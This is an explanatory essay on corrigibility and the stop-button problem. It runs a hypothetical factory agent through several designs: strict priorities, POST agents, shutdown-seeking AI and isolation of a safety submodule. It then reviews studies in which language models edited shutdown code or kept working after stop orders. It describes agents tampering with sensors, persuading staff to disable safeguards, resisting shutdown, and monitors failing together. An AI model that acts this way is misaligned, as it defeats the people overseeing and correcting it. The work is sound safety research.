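This is how a dictionary orders words, with the second letter counting only when the first letters match. Stopping with no output, $(1, 0)$, ranks above disobeying with any output, and the agent still prefers 100 units to 80 when both options are obedient. The ranking violates the *Archimedean property*, the assumption that enough of a smaller good always outweighs a larger one.

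A strict priority on obeying overrides would not stop the agent from using the fan to cool the thermometer, because the submodule would then never intervene and there would be no override to disobey. The agent's first priority would have to be keeping the submodule able to do its job. The model by Benavoli and colleagues has a similar gap, because the person has already chosen the instruction when the robot moves. They acknowledge that they leave out time, and with it the possibility that an agent might accept a loss now to be able to manipulate the button later.

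That priority is much harder to satisfy with certainty. Suppose running the belt creates a one-in-a-billion chance that vibration will loosen the thermometer's cable. An agent that first ranks its actions by the probability that the submodule keeps working will not run the belt, however many units are waiting. Its second priority affects its choice only when the probabilities are exactly equal, which may almost never happen. Benavoli and colleagues describe the same problem for a robot with a strict rule against killing. The robot might refuse to drive out for coffee because any car journey might kill someone.

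They reply that a stop order is easier to handle than a general moral rule because its meaning is fairly clear and people can build equipment to deal with its consequences. For example, a qualified pilot can take over when an autopilot shuts down, and the factory's backup controller has the same role. This answer works well for an order already given, since the agent can simply obey it. It works less well for a general duty to protect the submodule, because almost any movement in the plant might affect the submodule slightly.

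*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* makes access to the off switch a separate priority in a strict ranking. It proves that, for a single step, the best policy leaves the predicted chance of a successful shutdown unchanged. The agent then has no reason to keep making the switch more secure, but the engineers would still have to decide which tiny changes to ignore. The paper also proves that an agent can be corrigible without being a net benefit to people, and vice versa.

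Nobody has yet shown how to train a large neural network to rank outcomes this way reliably. Benavoli and colleagues suggest hard-coding the order of priorities and letting the system learn only the value of its tasks, but they leave the implementation to future work.

### No preference between a long run and a short one

Another approach removes some of the agent's preferences. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST), where a trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in a run. In a factory, such an agent would prefer making 1,000 units to making 900 in a run of ten shifts, but it would have no preference between either of those runs and one in which somebody shut it down after the first shift.

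Thornley calls this lack of preference a *preferential gap*. It can remain even after one of the runs improves, whereas an agent that was indifferent between two runs would prefer whichever gained an extra unit. The agent can therefore care about output when comparing runs of the same length, whatever that length is, without ranking long runs against short ones. Thornley's second theorem rules this out for an agent with complete preferences.

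Real choices are uncertain, so the agent also needs a way to rank actions that might lead to runs of several lengths. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies a property called Neutrality+. An agent with this property maximizes expected value but ignores how likely each length is. Suppose it can leave a shutdown button alone or spend 5 units making a press less likely:

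| Action | Chance of running all ten shifts | Output if stopped after one shift | Output after ten shifts | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 100 | 1,000 | 550 |
| Make a press less likely | 10% chance of a press, so 90% | 95 | 995 | 905 |

An ordinary agent compares 550 for leaving the button alone with 905 for interfering, so it interferes. The neutral agent compares the two options separately at each length. Leaving the button alone is better at both, by 100 to 95 and by 1,000 to 995, so the neutral agent doesn't interfere.

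In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train reinforcement-learning agents and language models to choose in this way. An agent that preferred one length of run would always pick it, so they treat random choice between lengths as a sign that the agent has no preference. Their reward function penalizes an agent for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. For instance, a second long run might earn slightly less than the first, so the agent does best by varying its choices.

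Thorstad describes how the researchers score the results in small grid worlds, where agents collect coins and can press a button to lengthen the run. If $P(\ell)$ is the probability that the agent's policy leads to a run of length $\ell$, its *neutrality* is

$$-\sum_{\ell} P(\ell)\log_2 P(\ell).$$

With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that chooses the longer run 90% of the time scores about 0.47. *Usefulness* measures how close the agent comes to the best possible result for whatever length the run turns out to have:

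$$\sum_{\ell} P(\ell)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[C \mid \ell]}{\mathbb{E}^*[C \mid \ell]},$$

where $C$ is the number of coins and the denominator is the most an agent could expect to collect in that time. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

These results show that designers can train the pattern of choice. They are weaker evidence about the preference behind it, because the training rewards variety. An agent that had only learned to seek that reward would also vary its choices in the grid worlds, but it might choose differently in a factory where nobody counted its choices.

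The larger problem for the factory is that a shift lasts equally long whether or not the backup controller takes over for part of it. An agent with POST therefore still prefers an uninterrupted shift worth 100 to an overridden one worth 30. As in the earlier one-shift example, tampering is worth 91.5 and safe running 80, so the agent still has a reason to use the fan.

The designers could instead measure a run's length by the time the agent spends in control, so that an override would count as shortening it. Using the fan would then reduce the value of an uninterrupted shift from 100 to 95 and that of an overridden shift from 30 to 25. Since the agent ignores how likely each kind of shift is, it wouldn't tamper. But suppose a safe shift has a tiny chance of a false alarm, which would reduce its value from 80 to 20. Risky running is then better both without an override (100 against 80) and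 with one (30 against 20), so the agent would run the ovens hot and leave the submodule to deal with the danger, as the compensated agent did.

An agent with POST may also be harder to deter. The engineers could discourage an ordinary agent from tampering by threatening to remove it from the plant if they caught it. If removal ends the run permanently, the neutral agent ignores the probability of removal, for the same reason that it doesn't resist shutdown. The proposal suits the emergency stop better than the submodule, because an agent that accepts being switched off may still tamper with the device that overrules it for ten seconds.

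### An agent that aims to be shut down

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose making shutdown the AI's only final goal. On its own, this goal is easy to achieve without doing anything useful for people. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a simple version in which every step earns a negative reward and shutdown earns zero. With a reward of −1 per step, ten steps of work score −10 and an immediate shutdown scores 0, so the agent switches itself off if it can.

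Goldstein and Robinson therefore make shutdown hard to reach and offer it in exchange for work. Suppose developers worry that an AI might learn to hack. They could lock its off button in a safe that the AI can open only by breaking a code, and promise to open the safe once the AI completes its tasks. As long as the AI can't break the code, it has a reason to do the work. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down before using the skill on anything else.

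Shutdown also has advantages over most other goals. Developers can define it fairly precisely, for example as computing use below some threshold. Once an AI has shut down, it can't do anything more to make sure that it succeeded, whereas an AI that has to make 1,000 paperclips can never be quite certain that it has succeeded and may go on counting them or making spares.

Conitzer develops the idea into a *shutdown safety valve*. The AI's primary goal is to shut down, and useful work is its next-best goal. It runs inside two nested sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any worrying ability can escape it and reach a simple, fast off button just outside. This AI would try to set off the safeguard, whereas an AI may try to avoid an ordinary tripwire. If the developers fear that the AI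 will manipulate people, they can include puzzles about what people are thinking, which open the inner sandbox when solved. These puzzles have to be easier than manipulating an actual person.

In the factory, engineers could put a shutdown command inside the submodule's software. An agent able to alter that software would then end its own run instead of disabling the safety checks. The backup controller would bring the plant to a safe state, and the engineers would learn that the software was vulnerable. To guard against misuse of the fan, they could also shut the agent down permanently whenever the thermometer showed a cool oven while the heater was on full. The agent might then use the fan on its first morning, which would reveal the weakness but leave the factory without an agent until somebody fixed it.

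The agent's goal has to be permanent shutdown. An agent that aimed to be overridden would overheat the ovens all day to trigger the override. Goldstein and Robinson add that an AI seeking only a temporary shutdown might first set up defences to stop anyone from disabling it permanently while it was off.

The main worry, which Soares and colleagues raised about the stop button, is that the agent will misbehave in order to be stopped. Goldstein and Robinson think the problem is less serious than it looks. They consider an AI that might first take power from people to make sure nobody could block its shutdown. People may fight back and prevent the shutdown, so the AI is more likely to succeed if it tries to shut down directly. People who notice what the AI is doing can also let it shut down immediately.

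This reply works better against a slow takeover than against a sudden swing of a robot arm, which may hurt someone before anybody can react. Giving in also teaches the agent that threats work. The submodule reduces the danger somewhat because it overrides a dangerous movement and leaves the agent running, no closer to its goal. But the engineers can hardly promise never to switch off an agent that keeps threatening people, so the agent still has some incentive to misbehave.

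Conitzer states an informal theorem that gives conditions under which the developers never build a dangerous AI. For every dangerous set of abilities, there must be a weaker set that is already enough to reach the button. The developers must test an AI with abilities between the two before they build anything more powerful. That AI must shut itself down immediately, and the developers must then stop building stronger ones. Conitzer considers these assumptions strong and uses them mainly to show where the plan could fail.

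The last assumption depends entirely on people. A manager whose agent has just switched itself off may restart it behind a stronger inner sandbox, and keep doing so until the valve no longer protects anyone. The AI may also acquire a slightly different goal from the one its designers intended. Goldstein and Robinson mention an AI that aims to press the button without being shut down, and one that aims to shut down as many times as possible. Conitzer adds that an AI trained always to complete its tasks might delay its shutdown until it had achieved its secondary goal, perhaps making major changes in the world along the way.

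### What these designs cost in performance

Thorstad argues that some solutions to the stop-button problem impose a high *safety tax*, meaning performance given up for the sake of safety. His example is the POST agent. In a grid world, a run might last two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses the button if it can collect more coins that way, while the POST agent presses it only half the time. If a short run yields one coin and a long run 100, the ordinary agent collects 100 coins and the POST agent averages 50.5. Both get the maximum score for usefulness, because each collects as many coins as possible in the time it has.

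Thorstad compares the neutral agent to somebody who refuses to pay taxes because they will be richer whether or not they go to jail. This person ignores how not paying affects their chance of going to jail, just as the neutral agent ignores how its choices affect how long it will run. Thorstad points out that designers can make the resulting loss as large as they like by adding coins to the longer run.

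The agent can lose any number of coins, but only a limited proportion of those available. An agent that chooses evenly between two lengths always collects at least half of what the better length offers, though with ten lengths the guaranteed share is only a tenth. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues recognize the problem and accept that the expected number of coins is closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness.

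A better reply is that the designers don't want the agent to decide how long it runs. Engineers set the factory's schedule, and if they want another hundred shifts, they can leave the agent on. Few of its actions would settle the length of the run outright, so it would seldom have to choose a length at random. Thornley argues that an agent with Neutrality+ can still be useful, since it does as well as it can for each possible run length. It would be less useful where staying in service takes effort. For instance, it might not order a spare cooling unit for its own computer if a breakdown would only end its run, so somebody else would have to order one.

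The other designs also have drawbacks. An agent that is 95% sure of its recipe loses 38.5 units if it defers to the flawed submodule, though better sensors would recover most of that loss. A strict priority on protecting the submodule could stop production over a negligible risk. An AI that aims to be shut down may spend its time trying to escape instead of working. Conitzer thinks designers can arrange the incentives so that the AI soon does better by giving up and working. He also expects AI companies to have commercial reasons to build systems that make such decisions well. But a company might remove the safety valve to save even the short time the AI spends trying to escape.

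Thorstad doesn't object to every safety tax, and accepts that protections for privacy, for example, may be worth a loss of performance. He argues that developers should find out how strongly AI systems resist shutdown before giving up much performance to prevent it. The factory's developers should also check what they count as a loss, because the extra 11.5 units per shift from tampering come from running hot ovens while the submodule can't detect the heat.

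## Whether it is enough to keep the submodule out of the agent's reach

An engineer might leave the agent's objective unchanged and isolate the safety submodule instead. If the agent can act on the plant only by sending commands through the submodule, and can't alter the submodule's hardware, sensors or power supply, then it can avoid overrides only by behaving safely, even if it wants to resist them.

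### What separation achieves

In the one-shift example, the agent ran safely when it couldn't use the fan, but the submodule doesn't have to be completely out of its reach. If tampering leaves a chance $p'$ of an override, a risky shift is worth $100 - 70p'$ units, which is less than the 80 units of a safe shift when $p'$ is above about 29%. An agent that could only reduce the chance of an override from 40% to 30% would therefore have no reason to tamper, even if tampering carried no penalty. Engineers can remove the reason to tamper by limiting how far tampering can lower the chance of an override, provided they know the most effective kind of tampering open to the agent.

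Holtman accepts that physical separation is often enough for limited agents. An emergency off switch can work for a self-driving car, as long as nothing the car controls can damage the switch or stop people from using it. The problem becomes hard when an agent can build or take control of new *actuators*, the devices through which it acts on the world. Holtman considers any sufficiently advanced agent with an internet connection able to do this.

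By this standard, the AI that adjusts two valves in the Japanese chemical plant is easy to contain. The imagined factory agent is much harder to contain if it writes control programs, orders parts and corresponds with the staff. An agent that can send a work order to a technician can have the technician do physical work that it can't do itself.

### The connections that remain

Independence standards keep a fault in the production controls from disabling the safety system, but they can't remove every connection between the two, because both deal with the same ovens and people.

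Even a separate submodule has to measure things the agent changes. A thermometer with its own wiring still measures air that the agent's fans move. The agent can also affect the submodule through software they share. In *The “big red button” is too late*, Arnold and Scheutz imagine a self-driving car that keeps learning on the road and loses the ability to recognize people waiting at junctions, because recognizing them made it slow down. A safety monitor that relied on the car's vision system would miss those people too.

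Maintenance can also connect the agent to the submodule. Somebody has to calibrate the thermometers and test the brakes, and part of the protection may be out of service during this work. If the agent schedules the work, or keeps the records that show what is due, it affects the submodule's condition without sending it a command.

People also set the limits, such as 250 °C, and engineers may revise them when the product changes or a limit looks too strict. Much of the evidence for such a decision comes from production data, which the agent may collect and summarize. The staff who can change a limit or switch off the submodule also have delivery dates to meet.

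Engineers can weaken these connections by putting sensors where the agent's equipment has little effect, having technicians keep their own records, and requiring independent measurements before anyone raises a limit. But they can't remove the connections altogether, and each new task they give the agent may add another.

### An agent that would resist if it could

Soares and colleagues object that it is unwise to build a system that wants to resist but cannot. Their concern is what happens when the separation fails. Separation removes the agent's opportunity to tamper but doesn't change how it ranks outcomes. The agent would still make 20 more units per shift without the submodule, so if a new fan or a technician's mistake gave it an effective way to tamper, it would have a reason to do so immediately. The engineers would have to find every such opening before the agent did, for as long as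 the plant ran.

Designers may not be able to list in advance every way the agent could reach the submodule. Soares and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. One resulting design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. The researchers had not foreseen this design, which the algorithm reached without any concept of radio, by keeping whatever worked.

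OpenAI had a more serious surprise in July 2026, when its models got past controls that should have cut them off from the internet during a security test, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The supposedly separate agents could also communicate through a software package management service they shared. OpenAI concluded that isolation alone cannot contain highly capable models.

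Safety engineers usually combine several protections because no single one is perfect. Holtman takes this approach to AI in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), calling for safety layers with independent failure modes. Suppose the submodule misses one dangerous event in 100, and a separate alarm also misses one in 100. If the failures are independent, both miss the same event once in 10,000. But if a single cause, such as a fault in a shared thermometer, also disables both once in 1,000 events, both miss about 11 in 10,000, and making either layer more accurate in other respects hardly helps.

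An AI monitor's failures can be strongly correlated. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, as part of its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. If each run had independently had a 50% chance of detecting an attack, only about one attack in 1,000 would have escaped all ten runs. Instead, half of the attacks escaped all ten, and the monitoring caught only eight of the 40 every time. Running the same monitor again is therefore a poor substitute for adding a different one.

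The calculation is even less reliable if the agent looks for gaps. Multiplying failure rates works for accidents because their timing doesn't depend on whether two protections are weak at once, but a capable agent with a reason to resist might wait for a moment when they are. The objection is strong against a plan that relies on separation alone, even in several layers.

This argument is much weaker against using separation as a backup. Holtman, who designed an objective meant to remove the incentive to resist, still wants other protections, because people may first discover a flaw in an objective through a disaster that nobody survives. Giving an agent no reason to tamper is one layer of protection, and it is likely to fail for different reasons than a sealed thermometer does. Nobody can yet inspect a large model well enough to confirm that it has no such reason, so the engineers would be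 wise to seal the thermometer anyway.

Arnold and Scheutz argue that a stop button may come too late and should be only one form of backup. They propose adding a protected part of the system that continually generates simulated situations and checks what the AI would do in them. In the factory, this might reveal that the agent would misuse the fan before it actually did. However, the AI must not be able to tell the simulations from reality, and current models sometimes recognize tests.

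### Missed hazards and false alarms

Keeping the agent away from the submodule protects the submodule's mistakes along with its correct decisions. Perez points out that even an escalator's stop button can fail, either because nobody presses it when someone is in danger or because someone presses it without cause and the sudden stop injures riders.

When danger is rare, even an accurate submodule produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and the submodule blocks 99% of the dangerous commands and 2% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 commands, it blocks 99 dangerous ones and 1,998 safe ones, so about 95% of its overrides are false alarms. The staff would soon expect any given override to be unnecessary.

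False alarms also increase the agent's incentive to tamper. Suppose they interrupt a tenth of safe shifts, reducing the value of each interrupted shift from 80 units to 20. Safe running is then worth 74 units on average, and the agent would give up as much as 22.5 units to use the fan on a risky shift, compared with 16.5 before. If the fan prevented every false alarm, an agent that intended to run safely would also gain by using it, because a safe shift would be worth 75 units after subtracting 5 units for the fan.

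Engineers who adjust the submodule based on the errors they can see will tend to make it more permissive until there is an accident. Every false alarm appears in the override log and lowers output, but missed hazards often go unnoticed, because a dangerous command that happens to do no harm looks like ordinary production.

### When resisting the override was right

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show the danger of a system that keeps acting on a false alarm. Boeing had added flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to improve the plane's handling when the nose was high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS acted against the pilots' commands on the basis of a sensor reading, though it wasn't a safety submodule in the strict sense. When one of two sensors showed too steep an angle in manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabilizer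 on the tail to push the nose down. Pilots could counter this with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again after five seconds.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, compares three flights on which a sensor gave a false reading. On one of them, a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the left sensor showed an angle about 20 degrees higher than the right. After several nose-down movements, the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric motor that moved the stabilizer. When he reconnected it, the problem returned almost immediately, so he disconnected it again. The crew adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight and landed.

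On the aircraft's next flight, a different crew faced the same fault. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each push, though only partly for the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently used the cutout switches but later reconnected the motor while struggling to keep the nose up. MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

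On these flights, the pilots were right to resist. The first Lion Air crew survived because they could disable the system that was overruling them. If Boeing had put that system out of their reach, they would have had to counter it repeatedly until they landed.

Indonesia's official investigation found that MCAS relied on a single sensor and that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to a malfunction, according to Associated Press' *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019). The investigators also identified maintenance problems. In the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), a former head of accident investigation at the US aviation regulator said the investigators' report confirmed failures by Boeing and the regulator.

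The NTSB criticized Boeing for assuming that pilots would promptly recognize and correct an unexpected movement of the stabilizer. Boeing had tested pilots' responses to such movements in a simulator, but the tests didn't reproduce the faulty sensor, which on the real flights also set off speed and altitude warnings and made the control column shake. Boeing was therefore relying on pilots to correct a mistaken override without having checked whether they could do so in those conditions. A factory agent that can't resist the submodule can't correct a mistaken override, so the submodule has to be more reliable or somebody else has to be able to intervene.

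Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree, pushes the nose down only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes harder than the pilots can counter with the control column. Requiring agreement reduces false alarms but makes missed hazards more likely. Suppose each sensor has one chance in 1,000 of showing danger when there is none, and one in 1,000 of missing a real danger. If the sensors fail independently, the error rates are approximately as follows:

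| The submodule acts if danger shows on | False alarms | Missed hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Both of two sensors | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500 |
| At least two of three sensors | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 |

A third sensor makes both errors rare. It also means the factory agent would have to distort the readings of two thermometers to prevent an override, which should be difficult if the engineers place them where one fan can't cool both.

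An agent with a cutout switch, like those on the 737 MAX, would use it whether it had correctly noticed a broken thermometer or just wanted hotter ovens. An agent that is confident and wrong may have the same reason to bypass a fallible submodule as one that is right. Unlike an aircraft, a factory can usually wait in a safe state while somebody investigates, so the agent can report the suspected fault and leave the switch to a technician with another thermometer.

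### People who bypass machine guards

The technician may be under pressure to use the switch too readily. Factory workers have long faced a similar choice with machine safeguards, the doors, fences and light barriers that keep people away from moving parts. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, from the German accident insurers (DGUV), reports a survey of 839 people, most of them safety professionals, conducted between 2020 and 2022. They estimated that people had bypassed safeguards on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and only for certain tasks on 17.2%. For companies in the wood and metal industries, the estimate was 39.6%.

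*Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), an earlier German study, drew on about 1,000 safety experts and a detailed examination of about 200 machines. DGUV reports the study's estimate that people had bypassed safeguards on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines, for reasons that included simplifying or speeding up their work. Bypassing may have become less common since then, as 57.3% of respondents to the later survey believed. But the two figures are hard to compare, because both are estimates by experts and the later survey recruited people through trade fairs, journals and social media.

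In the later survey, 63.3% of respondents listed finding and clearing faults among the tasks for which people most often bypass safeguards, and about half listed setting up or repairing machines. Workers need to see the moving parts during these tasks, and some machines have no safe mode that allows this. Respondents said people bypassed light barriers and similar devices much less often than movable guards, and DGUV notes that such devices generally get in the way less.

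Just over half the respondents said that a superior in a company they worked for or supervised had known of a bypassed safeguard. The estimated share of machines with bypassed safeguards was 33% where superiors tolerated the practice and 22.9% elsewhere. DGUV observes that managers often put productivity before safety when the two conflict. About a quarter of respondents knew of an accident caused by a bypassed safeguard. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) puts the number of such injuries at around 10,000 a year.

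These surveys show that lost time and production lead people to disable protections meant for their own bodies, often with a manager's knowledge. They can't show what an AI would do, since a worker who bypasses a guard risks injury and may only want to finish a repair that the guard makes impossible. But the factory agent itself might not have to tamper with the submodule, because the staff may disable it unprompted if its overrides delay deliveries often enough. An agent that wanted this would have little trouble persuading them.

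KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), published by Germany's occupational safety standards commission, recommends reducing users' incentive to bypass safeguards by paying more attention to what they need. This agrees with the one-shift calculation, in which making safe running more productive discouraged tampering more than making overrides harsher did. A submodule that rarely interrupts safe work gives both the agent and the staff less reason to get rid of it.

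### A central halt for AI models

There is still no effective way to stop many AI systems. Perez used two language models to classify reports of harm involving AI and found no stop in roughly 80% of 1,213 incidents. Where a stop was possible in principle but absent, what was missing was mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents, and mostly the legal or institutional authority to act for informational, economic and societal harms.

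OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out a layered approach that combines training models to behave as intended, restricting what they can reach, blocking dangerous activity and monitoring what they do. According to 日本時事新聞, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research because it doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm. Once employees use a model for real work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, and OpenAI depends more on the model's own behaviour. A factory agent with more connections to the plant and its staff would also require its operators to depend more on its behaviour.

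OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The system acts in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. The models' output also stops if Control Room fails, so an agent has little reason to break it, since doing so would stop its own output.

The remaining delay exists because the computers briefly store the result of each permission check, and OpenAI is working to reduce the delay. Thirty-five seconds is fast for a research project but too slow for a moving machine, since a carriage travelling at 2 metres per second would cover 70 metres in that time. A factory needs an automatic submodule for such dangers, and could use a central halt for slower ones, such as an agent that has been making a thermometer give false readings for days.

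The 35 seconds also start only when somebody decides to stop the model. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring detected within 15 minutes that an agent in training had gained limited access to the internet. A person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the job stopped only after another two and a half hours. Axios reports that, to prevent long delays, OpenAI's staff must pause the activity unless they identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. If most alerts are false, the staff will be under pressure to dismiss them quickly, much as factory workers are to bypass a guard that keeps interrupting their work.

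## How current AI agents respond to being stopped

OpenAI's central halt works whether or not the model cooperates. Other researchers have tested what language models do when they can keep working after being told to stop, or can interfere with the mechanism that would stop them. The results are evidence about whether an agent with a reason to resist being stopped acts on it. They are only indirect evidence about how agents respond to an automatic override, because nearly all the tests use a deliberate shutdown or an order to stop.

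### A shutdown partway through a list of problems

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models. Several leading models of 2025, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with a shutdown program to finish a simple task.

In the procedure Thorstad describes, each model had to solve a list of maths problems, running a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

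Those runs contained no instruction to allow the shutdown. When the user's message included one, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that Grok 4 should allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task reduced its rate only to 67%. Adding that the instruction took priority over all other instructions reduced the rate to 2%.

Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the *system prompt* than when it was in the user's message. Developers put their own instructions in the system prompt, which comes before the user's messages, and OpenAI trains its models to give it more weight. Some models interfered up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to.

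*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), which reports an earlier round of the same experiments, found large differences between models. o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs, while Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never did, with or without an instruction to allow it. OpenAI's codex-mini, a programming model, interfered in 47% of runs even when instructed to allow the shutdown whether or not it had finished. Since Grok 3 never resisted and Grok 4 usually did, a factory that upgrades its model can't assume the new version will behave like the old one.

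Thorstad considers this weak evidence that AI systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. It comes from one study of one harmless task, and most of the resistance that persisted despite a clear instruction came from one model. That the task was harmless matters less for the factory, where the worry is an agent that cools a thermometer to make a few more units.

### What clearer instructions change

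In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and read the model's written reasoning. They used a stricter measure than Schlatter and colleagues, passing the model only if it immediately ran the command that would shut it down. Trying to save its work first counted as a failure. They ran 1,000 episodes in each condition.

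| Instructions or situation | Accepted the shutdown immediately |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Allow a shutdown if one comes | 84% |
| Allowing it comes before everything else, and this is how to do it | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No special instruction, but the shutdown comes after the task is complete | 100% |

The last three conditions also produced full obedience from o3 and o4-mini, in about 500 episodes each.

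Some of the earlier failures were misunderstandings. Gemini sometimes issued no command, which it mistook for the way to accept a shutdown. In 89% of its failures with the simpler instruction, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

A one-week project published on the blog of BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, repeated the comparison on o4-mini, using the original measure. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with the 23.4% that Schlatter and colleagues found in the same condition. It did not resist in any of 100 runs with instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's.

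Zero resistance in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%, and zero in 1,000 with about 0.3%. An agent in a factory might face thousands of overrides a year, so even at the lower rate it could try to resist several times. Google DeepMind doesn't claim that its wording would work elsewhere. Its researchers found that the clarified instructions written by Schlatter and colleagues worked less well than their own, although both gave shutdown priority. An engineer could easily write an instruction that looks clear and find out later that it wasn't clear enough.

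Commenters on Google DeepMind's post disagree with one of the researchers about what the result means. One commenter argues that the models probably do work out that avoiding shutdown would help them finish the task, but give more weight to an explicit instruction. If so, developers can suppress the bad behaviours they think to mention, but the reasoning that leads to them remains. The researcher replies that a model trying to finish a particular task is enough to explain the results, and that they are no evidence of a general drive to survive. The commenter answers that reasoning about a particular task is what people had been worried about all along.

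The commenter's point applies directly to the factory, where the agent's reason to tamper is to produce output, not to survive. But the experiment also shows that a clear instruction can outweigh such a reason, at least in these models and on this task.

Such an instruction is harder to write for an override. Google DeepMind could tell the model exactly how to accept the shutdown because the model only had to run one command. The factory's engineers could tell the agent not to interfere with the safety submodule, but the agent needs the ventilation fan for ordinary work, so they would have to explain which uses of the fan count as interference. They would have to do the same for everything else that might affect a sensor.

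### A robot dog with a shutdown button

Palisade Research, which also ran the experiments with maths problems, published *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* in February 2026. It describes the test closest to a machine on a factory floor. A language model controlled a robot dog and had to patrol a room, using images from the dog's camera and sending it movement commands. Pressing a large red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would shut the robot down on its next action.

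When the model saw a person press the button, it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 simulated trials, for example by changing the shutdown code. With only ten physical trials, the true rate on the robot could be from about 11% to 60%, so the two results don't conflict. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made resistance less common but did not eliminate it in simulation.

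The model could resist only because the shutdown depended on code it could edit and it had time to act after someone pressed the button. An emergency stop that cut the motor's power directly would have removed both opportunities. The test is therefore better evidence of what a model may try than of what it could achieve in a well-built plant.

The delay is another difference between the robot dog and the factory. The submodule acts before an unsafe command reaches the machines, so an agent trying to avoid the override would have to interfere beforehand, as with the fan. The robot dog had no reported reason to act before it saw the press.

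### Stop orders during software work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of situations. The team includes Thornley, who proved the stop-button theorems discussed earlier. They cut short a recording of an AI agent at work, add an order to stop, and give the recording to a model as if the work were its own. The model's next response shows whether it would stop. The test harness records any further commands but doesn't carry them out.

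The recordings came from three collections of software work: bugs from real software projects (SWE-bench Verified), tasks that an agent performs by typing commands (Terminal-Bench 2), and real developers' sessions with coding agents (SWE-chat). The researchers took 50 tasks or sessions from each collection and inserted each of six differently worded orders at ten points, which made 63,000 tests across seven models.

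The models could also check who had sent a shutdown order, because each order carried a cryptographic signature and the instructions identified the trusted operator's key. A model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask for the signature to be checked before deciding. A model counted as resisting if it postponed, refused or went on working.

Agents resisted being stopped in only 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below about 0.3% on all three. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench, although the same model resisted in only 0.9% of tests on SWE-bench. A low rate in one kind of work is therefore poor evidence of a low rate in another, and none of the three test sets involved running a factory.

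These rates are far below the 88% to 95% that Thorstad reports from the maths test, but the tests measure different things. The maths test gave the models an unfinished task and a way to interfere with the shutdown, and at first didn't instruct them to allow it. *ShutdownMod* gives a direct order and a button for obeying it, and offers no mechanism to disable. The lower rates therefore don't show that newer models have become safer.

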